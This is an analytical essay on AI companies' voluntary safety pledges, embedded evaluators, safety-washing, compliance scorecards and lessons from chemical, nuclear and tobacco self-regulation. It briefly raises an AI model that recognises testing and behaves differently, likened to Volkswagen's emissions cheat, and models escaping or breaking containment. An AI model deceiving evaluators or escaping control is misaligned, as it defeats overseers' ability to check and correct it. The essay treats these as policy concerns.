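Anthropic's terms come close to Spence's condition. Six desks and six laptops cost almost nothing, but letting outsiders look around and publish what they find hurts a company with bad practices much more than one with good practices. OpenAI's restrictions reduce this difference. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so a company with something to hide would find these terms easier to accept. Apollo did keep the right to explain its limits in public, including when OpenAI declines to confirm something. That has some value because readers can draw conclusions from a long list of refusals.

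OpenAI's restrictions don't show that it has something to hide. It might have limited access to protect valuable research, and it had four outside organisations to manage at once. Some of the assessments are also closer to ordinary help than to inspection. Goodfire's findings, for example, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug and improve models, which makes the assessment a reducible cost in CSET's terms.

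Anthropic's pledge deserves some discounting too. Amodei proposed a rule that his own company was well placed to keep, since METR already knew its systems. UA.News reports that evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Both companies were also under pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. That is true of the law, but a company being sued by a state has good reasons to invite inspectors in.

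OpenAI said that its programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and four assessors with limited access could plausibly meet that standard. A company that has made two promises can cite whichever is easier to keep, so a weak pledge that everyone signs can help a company retreat from a strong one.

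In early December it was too soon for either arrangement to have produced much evidence. If Apollo's four months began with its announcement, they will end in March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, which should finish sooner. The evidence to look for is an unflattering report that the company allowed to be published, since a careless developer would have tried hardest to prevent one.

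Even then, publication doesn't oblige anyone to fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without other rules, such as a requirement to correct the faults the evaluators find.

### New means of verification

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that companies and governments often can't prove that they are behaving well even when they are. One reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Another is that the information that would reassure outsiders may also help thieves, expose users' private data or give away trade secrets.

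Cars are much simpler than AI models, yet Volkswagen fooled regulators for years with software that reduced emissions during official tests. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead regulators in the same way, without anyone at the company that built it intending this.

Brundage thinks the lack of proof makes companies less safe, because a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are being careful will cut corners to avoid falling behind. Several promises in Anthropic's current policy depend on its competitors' safeguards. Without a way to check those safeguards, nobody can tell whether the conditions have been met, so the promises may never take effect.

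His remedies start with deciding what outsiders need to know. Neutral auditors could then vouch for a company's claims without publishing the evidence, and laws could require every company to disclose the same facts, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by going first. Rivals could also share information a little at a time and continue only if the others do. Governments would need to track the computing power used for AI, since a company or state that might have a secret data centre will remain under suspicion however open it is about its other data centres.

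His most original proposal is an international system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's bounties for reports of fraud. One of his examples is a developer that shows its auditors a different model from the one it uses. A bounty makes a false claim more costly without adding much to the cost of a true one. The system would need safeguards against people who invent accusations or reveal dangerous secrets to collect the money.

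He also recommends prominent trials. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to find out whether they could verify limits on underground tests. The work at Anthropic and OpenAI could serve a similar purpose if the evaluators report which claims they could check as well as their conclusions. Brundage wrote that pre-deployment testing had fallen far short of the standard he wanted. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can see much more than testers who receive a finished model, but they still depend on the company to show them everything.

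## Safety-washing: adoption without the conduct

Only a few AI companies have outside evaluators working inside them, so for most pledges the public learns what a company did from the company itself. This allows safety-washing, in which a company presents its conduct as safer than it is to gain trust or ward off regulation.

"Safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a company or product is for the environment. In July 2022 Adam Scholl used the word as the title of a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. His opening example was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, and Scholl saw the same thing starting to happen with AI safety. By early 2023 other people who worried about AI had described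 several ways a company could do this, such as hiring a safety team and featuring it in interviews but giving it no power, or picking the most convenient approach to safety and ignoring the rest.

Some people objected to the term "safety-washing" from the start. We can measure a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about how to make advanced AI safe, so a critic could apply the term to anyone who merely preferred a different approach. Suppose a researcher thinks the arguments that AI could cause human extinction are weak and works on stopping chatbots from giving bad medical advice. She is making AI safer as she understands it, and she isn't deceiving anyone.

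The objection is much weaker if we compare a company's conduct with its own claims instead of with the critic's idea of safety. If a company says it tests every model before release, whether it does so doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the tests.

### Telling it apart from honest failure

Orrin and Halden, the two invented companies from earlier, both pledged to have an outside laboratory test each model before release. Suppose Orrin's laboratory withdraws at the last minute and Orrin releases its model anyway, while Halden continues with tests it was already paying for.

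| What the company did | What it tells the public | What this is |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin released an untested model | "We missed our commitment, and here is why" | A broken promise |
| Orrin released an untested model | "An outside laboratory tests all our models" | Safety-washing |
| Halden ran its usual tests | "We were already doing this" | A weak rule, faithfully kept |
| Halden ran its usual tests | "We have accepted a costly new restraint" | Safety-washing |

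Orrin's conduct is the same in the first two rows, and Halden's is the same in the last two, so only the description changes. A company can therefore break a promise without safety-washing, or safety-wash while keeping all its promises.

To tell these apart, an outsider needs to know what the company's staff knew when they made the claim. If Orrin's press office hadn't heard about the laboratory, the false statement was a mistake, and the press office should correct it once somebody points it out. If the statement is still on the website six months after an engineer complained about it, it is hard to explain as a mistake. Budgets also help, because a company that sincerely meant to do something usually spent money on it before the effort failed.

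OpenAI's "superalignment" team shows how hard the judgement can be. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders had only this announcement to judge by until the team's two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Three of the four years remained, but OpenAI closed the team that month, and repeated refusals look more like a promise that managers didn't intend to honour than one they couldn't keep.

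In 2024 the word acquired another meaning. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined a set of general ability tests into one capability score for each model and checked how closely standard safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, so a developer could train a bigger model, do no safety work, and report progress on safety. The fault is in the tests, and the developer may report its scores accurately and sincerely believe they mean something. Checking a claim about conduct requires examining the conduct, but detecting this kind of safety-washing requires comparing the model with others of similar ability.

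### Scoring the White House commitments

The best attempt to check a set of AI pledges against conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Companies began making these commitments in July 2023, and the paper scored all 16 that had signed by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For example, a promise of care for "societal risks" became four questions, about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.

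Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. A company got the point if these documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although it had signed a year after the first group. The average was 53%, or 52% in the summary Wang and colleagues published with the conference version. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, took the top six places.

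| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's summary and main text differ. The summary counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but the detailed table gives it full marks. By either count, most signatories had published no evidence of protecting their model weights, one of their more serious promises.

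The best score is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the companies got full credit for marking the output of audio and image models because they made no such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which, as Wang and colleagues note, any company with something to sell would do anyway. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

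Because the evidence came only from the companies' publications, a company that protects its weights without disclosing how gets the same zero as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the companies never promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting.

A zero is stronger evidence of non-compliance if a company that had complied would probably have said so. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a signatory has a programme for catching disloyal employees, and that a company with one would mention it publicly only a fifth of the time. If the company says nothing, the chance that it has a programme falls to about 55%. Now suppose the observer sees the same 60% chance that the company has a scheme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in AI models. The scheme is useless if nobody hears about it, so a company that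 has one will advertise it perhaps 95% of the time. Silence then lowers the chance to about 7%. Eight companies got no points for such schemes, and those zeros are much better evidence of a broken promise than the eleven for weight security.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with organisations that fight child abuse, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting that abuse there.

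The most direct evidence of safety-washing comes from companies' own accounts of how they kept their commitments. Meta claimed that it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the promise was to share more than public information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both claims overstate what the companies had shown. Whoever wrote them may simply have read the commitments loosely, because the wording allowed it. Even Wang's two scorers, who had studied the text closely, disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

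Wang and colleagues also didn't measure whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better.

### Later scorecards

Since then, publishers of scorecards have tried to get around the companies' silence in different ways. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to fill in a questionnaire and gives the answers, with public evidence, to a panel of outside experts who award grades. Its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, the highest grade, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very powerful systems. Those grades measure companies against the panel's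 view of good practice, so a company can get a D without having broken any promise. The Institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is a reason to read the evidence behind each grade.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose 2023 edition gave Wang and colleagues their method, measures only disclosure. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made the questions harder. The 2025 grading of twelve companies' safety frameworks, which found weak rules for halting development, examined the text of the policies and required no knowledge of how the companies behaved.

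So none of these scorecards can establish safety-washing, because each lacks an independent record of what the companies did. The chemical industry has one.

### What Responsible Care did to pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It was the most prominent of several events that damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation in the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

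Responsible Care was demanding on paper, but it specified activities and let companies decide what results to aim for. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year on a form its chief executive signed, and no outsider checked it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a velvet glove without an iron fist. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had expelled nobody.

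King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), could test the programme because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions every year. They took reports from about 1,500 chemical companies for 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Then they estimated each factory's expected emissions from its size and its part of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

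Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large, well-known companies and those in dirtier parts of the industry. In what King and Lenox call a smoke screen, a company with a bad record has more to gain from membership because people will assume it is as careful as the other members.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their industry. Compared with the period before the programme began, the non-members' yearly rate of reducing toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by about two. The industry cut its toxic emissions nearly in half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though non-members were speeding up more.

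King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse. Members differed from other companies before they joined, and some of those differences don't appear in the data. To account for them, the researchers compared each company with itself over time, and members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

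### Separating the joiners from the joining

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem, which statisticians call self-selection. A programme can look effective because its members would have behaved well anyway, as with the IMF treaty. But if the companies that join are the ones that find it hardest to cut pollution, a simple comparison with non-members will make the programme look useless even if it helps.

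Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins Responsible Care as a whole but pollutes plant by plant. If Dow Chemical joined because of political pressure on its New Jersey plant, for example, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They therefore used features of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, which let them isolate the part of a plant's membership that its own circumstances don't explain. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

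The method works only if those predictors have no other influence on the plant's pollution. This may not be true, since a company that learns to cut waste in New Jersey might do the same in Louisiana. The researchers found no sign of a problem in their statistical checks, though such checks can't rule one out.

Before the correction, members' plants released about a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. After it, the gap shrank to about 5% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so most of the original gap was due to which companies joined. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so if the programme reduced pollution on average, the reduction was very small.

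When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect differ between periods, they found that members' pollution intensity was 7% to 9% higher than equivalent non-members'. People usually repeat this result, but it comes from a few versions of the analysis and was only borderline significant. If it is right, joining cancelled out about a year of the industry's normal progress. The researchers suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

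The programme failed on pollution but may have reduced accidents. In a 2013 paper on accidents at chemical plants, the same two researchers used similar data, again corrected for self-selection, and estimated that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. Companies had created the programme in response to an industrial accident, and plant managers may have given priority to the codes on safety.

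One explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic air mostly harms the neighbours. The company therefore has good reason to use whatever it learns from other members about preventing explosions. If the same pattern holds for AI, we should expect frontier developers to keep pledges to protect their model weights, which are valuable to them, better than pledges about harms that would fall mostly on strangers.

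### Outside checks and discipline

The association began to require certification by outside auditors in 2002. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, and they recommended testing whether certification made a difference. Their results therefore apply to a programme without outside checks or penalties, which also fairly describes the 2023 White House commitments.

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Institute inspects its members' plants. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

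The comparison suggests that self-regulation works better when a regulator backs it, but the two industries differ in other ways. Nuclear companies were few, and they hardly competed with each other because the government regulated their business. A company that spent more on safety therefore didn't lose customers to a careless rival. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete fiercely. King and Lenox concluded that a programme like Responsible Care probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Those outsiders have to be able to see what the company is doing. American chemical companies were among the most closely measured in the world in 2000, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

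### Promises made under threat

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They looked at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations, under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduced penalties for companies that did so. Short and Toffel examined whether the facilities' compliance then improved.

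Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. A threat aimed at one company gives it a reason to make a promise quickly, but that reason disappears once the promise has been made, whereas regular inspection applies to everybody and makes it worthwhile to keep a promise for years.

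This is discouraging for pledges that companies make to head off legislation. If such a pledge succeeds, the law doesn't pass, and no regulator checks whether the company keeps it. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulations covering the same matters came into force, and no federal law did. No agency supervises the 2026 White House accord either.

The comparison is inexact because the threats that Short and Toffel studied came from an agency that could already punish the facility, while a legislature considering an AI bill may never pass it. A bill that stays under discussion for years could also work a little like surveillance, but only for as long as companies believed that a scandal might revive it.

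Outsiders can also approve a company's commitment without checking what the company does, as corporate climate targets show. The Science Based Targets initiative checks whether companies' targets for cutting greenhouse gases match the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied companies with approved targets that reported falling emissions from the electricity they bought. Many had bought renewable energy certificates, which accounting rules let companies use to count their electricity as clean, but which probably add little new clean power. Without the certificates, the companies' combined emissions were no longer falling fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. An AI auditor could likewise approve a good testing policy while the developer meets it with easy tests.

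### Pledges as hostages

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that even an insincere public promise gives journalists, courts and a company's own staff a way to hold the company to its word. On this view, a company that signs for the publicity may later have to behave better than it intended.

Staff are probably the most important of the three, since they know what the company is doing. Leike's complaint about computing power would have meant little to outsiders if OpenAI hadn't promised a specific amount. But a company can make it expensive for staff to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A pledge binds a company more strongly if the company also promises not to punish people who say the pledge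 has been broken.

To hold a company to a promise, journalists need one that is easy to check. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, reporters noticed within weeks and cited the commitments Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google called the release experimental and published a short report in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments probably made the report appear sooner, but they didn't make it thorough or delay the model's release.

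Courts can penalize companies for misleading claims, but a case against Nike shows the possible side effects. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it for false advertising. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that the law on misleading advertisements could apply to such statements. The case was settled the next year for $1.5 million, before a court had decided whether Nike's statements were true. While the case was pending, Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report. If every claim about conduct can lead to a lawsuit, a careful company may say less, and researchers like Wang and her colleagues would have even less to score.

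California's SB 53 tries to prevent safety-washing by making disclosure compulsory. Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which roughly separates honest mistakes from safety-washing. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

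A pledge can also protect the company that makes it. As King and Lenox pointed out, a chemical company sued over pollution could cite Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. An AI developer whose model helped somebody commit a crime could cite the White House accord in the same way, and this might persuade a jury.

Whether a pledge exposes a company to criticism or protects it from criticism depends a lot on the wording. A journalist can check in an afternoon whether a company published a safety report on the day it released a model. It is hard to show that a company has failed to "advance privacy" or "protect children", as the 2023 commitments put it, because almost any large company can point to something it has done toward those goals.

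## Rules that benefit the companies they bind

A company can pay every year to comply with a safety rule and still end up richer than it would have been without the rule. Its agreement is then weak evidence that the rule is good. Outsiders easily miss such gains because the costs are real and the company can show the bills.

### Costs that weigh more on rivals

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy of supporting a burden on everyone because competitors bear more of it. A large company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices has to sell at a loss until the competitor gives up. Raising the competitor's costs is cheaper, and it pays off even if the competitor survives, because the competitor has to charge more or sell less.

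Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $50 million a year on tests, outside evaluators and reports. That is 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. The smaller company raises its prices, and customers who spend $100 million a year move to the larger one. If the larger company keeps 60 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving them, it gains $60 million, which is $10 million more than the law costs it. If only half as much business moved, the larger company would lose $20 million overall, and supporting the law would go against its financial interest. An outsider who knew only about the $50 million couldn't tell whether the company would gain or lose from the law it supported.

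The strategy works best when a cost doesn't grow with the size of the company. Many AI safety rules impose such costs, because testing a model costs about the same whether a million people use it or a hundred million. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. Anthropic published a regulatory framework in June 2026 that would do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would cover only companies that train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up would pay nothing, so the complaint that safety rules crush start-ups is a weak objection to this framework. The burden would be heaviest, relative to revenue, on a company that had just passed the thresholds.

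A rule can also cost competitors of the same size different amounts. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mine owners of agreeing on a high industry-wide wage to drive small mines out. The large mines had more machines and needed fewer miners per ton, so a wage rise cost them less per ton. The interests of two equally large mines would have conflicted in the same way if only one had bought the machines.

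A Massachusetts senate bill would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with the other companies over it. The bill may favor Anthropic, which has helped to pass other state safety laws and already has METR's team working in its offices, so it would have less to change than a developer starting from nothing. If that explains the split, Anthropic's position is little evidence of whether evaluations every four months would catch a dangerous model.

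### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave such alliances their best-known name in a 1983 essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops had to close that day. They didn't have to defend the ban in public because the Baptists already did, and a politician who voted for it could please both groups.

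The bootleggers' gain doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drinking. But people who profit from a rule often care a lot about its details, and this can make the rule worse. In the late 1970s, after a change in the Clean Air Act, American regulators required new coal-fired power stations to remove a share of the sulphur from their smoke even if their coal contained very little. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal, and the requirement removed much of the reason to switch. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that a simple limit on emissions would have achieved more for less money.

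An AI developer can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Its researchers may want a testing law because they fear what their models could do, while its lobbyists focus on the clause that determines which state laws it would override.

### Other ways to gain

A company may support a mild rule to displace a stricter one. In the United States it can do this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

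Another argument for preemption has nothing to do with weak rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most. If he is right, a single national rule could lower small companies' costs relative to those of large ones, the opposite of raising rivals' costs. His group's members include large companies that would also save money, so his claim needs checking too.

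Companies also gain legal certainty from a rule, because knowing what the law requires can help them plan releases, reassure customers and borrow more cheaply. These gains go to every company the rule covers, so a whole industry can support a rule without anyone hoping to hurt a competitor.

A rule can also preserve a company's lead. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and a law makes both wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The leader is still three months ahead after the wait, which helps it if it was about to be overtaken. But if its better model would have sped up its research enough to extend the lead to six months, the law hurts it. To tell whether a developer's support for such a law goes against its interest, an observer would need to know whether the developer expects to pull ahead or fall behind, and the company is unlikely to say.

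### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when Congress debated the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco, restricted advertising, banned cigarettes with flavours other than menthol, and required companies to get FDA permission before selling new products. Philip Morris had supported FDA regulation for years and had negotiated over an earlier version of the law with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, which opponents nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

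Limits on advertising hurt Marlboro less than companies trying to win smokers over, because smokers already knew Marlboro. Cigarettes on sale in February 2007 could also stay on the market without permission, which favoured established brands.

President Barack Obama signed the law in June 2009. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard sued over its advertising limits that summer, but Philip Morris did not join them. Five years later, Philip Morris still had about half the market. The FDA did not decide its first applications for new products under one of the law's main routes until June 2013, when it approved two and rejected four. Both approved cigarettes were Lorillard's, so the process did let through some products from Philip Morris's competitors.

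The law also seems to have done some good. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the ban on flavoured cigarettes reduced the probability that a teenager smoked by 17%, although teenagers partly offset the benefit by using more menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes. In January 2025 the FDA used its powers under the law to propose a limit on nicotine low enough to make cigarettes much less addictive. That would hurt Philip Morris at least as much as anyone else. The company had good commercial reasons to support the law, but the law also let the FDA write further rules that the company might oppose.

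### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI had become dangerous enough to need binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a framework published at the same time, Anthropic said that Congress shouldn't override state law unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

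In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with several colleagues. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

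On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

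The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and with the principles for legislation that Amodei published six weeks later.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet federal standards | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out required tests |
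| Stopping a model | A stronger emergency power to shut models down | A judge must find an imminent risk of catastrophe | The government can block training or use if abilities pass set limits and safeguards haven't kept up |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Overrides the same kinds, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Sets a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

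Critics thought the draft was worse than the bill Congress already had. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that a judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He concluded that courts would probably find it harder to restrain a frontier developer than under existing law.

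Hashim also objected that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override many state laws, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. The tobacco law was much better in this respect because the FDA could tighten the rules without going back to Congress.

The threshold drew criticism for being so high. Mother Jones complained that the government couldn't intervene over a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or over other harms such as fraud. Baker Botts observed that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The threshold could still be met, because it concerns the damage a model might do, and a small break-in can be evidence of a large risk. But the Commerce Department would have to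 prove that risk to a judge in detail, and probably quickly.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" in comments that Mowshowitz quoted on his blog. He gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other developers had, and liked the provisions for auditors who work continuously and get better access to information. But he thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and warned that without government licences, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

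Bullock also suggested an honest reason for limiting the government's power. The draft had cut back the powers that a president could most easily abuse against an AI company they disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Mowshowitz accepted that the fear was real but thought Anthropic was more afraid of a government that enforced rules against it than of one too weak to enforce them against everybody.

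Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced with his own comments. He said the draft translated the June framework for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He also said that the thresholds came from California law and that a strong court check would guard against abuse, though he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government could never use the power. He promised to rewrite the clause on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

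Cimino also pointed to improvements over earlier proposals. A court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. The reporting duty appears to cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though it did far less than $1 billion in damage. The draft would not protect companies from lawsuits under ordinary state liability law, which would have been one of the most valuable benefits they could have asked for.

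The reply is reasonable about the thresholds but weak about state laws. Anthropic had said in June that federal rules should override state ones only in exchange for a strong national standard, and its own draft didn't meet that condition. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that parts of the draft were weaker than existing state laws. A company might reasonably propose a compromise that could pass a divided Congress, but by October the FRONTIER Act was already such a compromise. Whether the draft is evidence that Anthropic accepts tough regulation depends on what Anthropic would have escaped as well as what it offered to do.

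### After the midterms

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the deal on state laws began to change. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new FRONTIER Act under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't yet agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

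Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles much closer to what the critics had wanted. He said a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He asked for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

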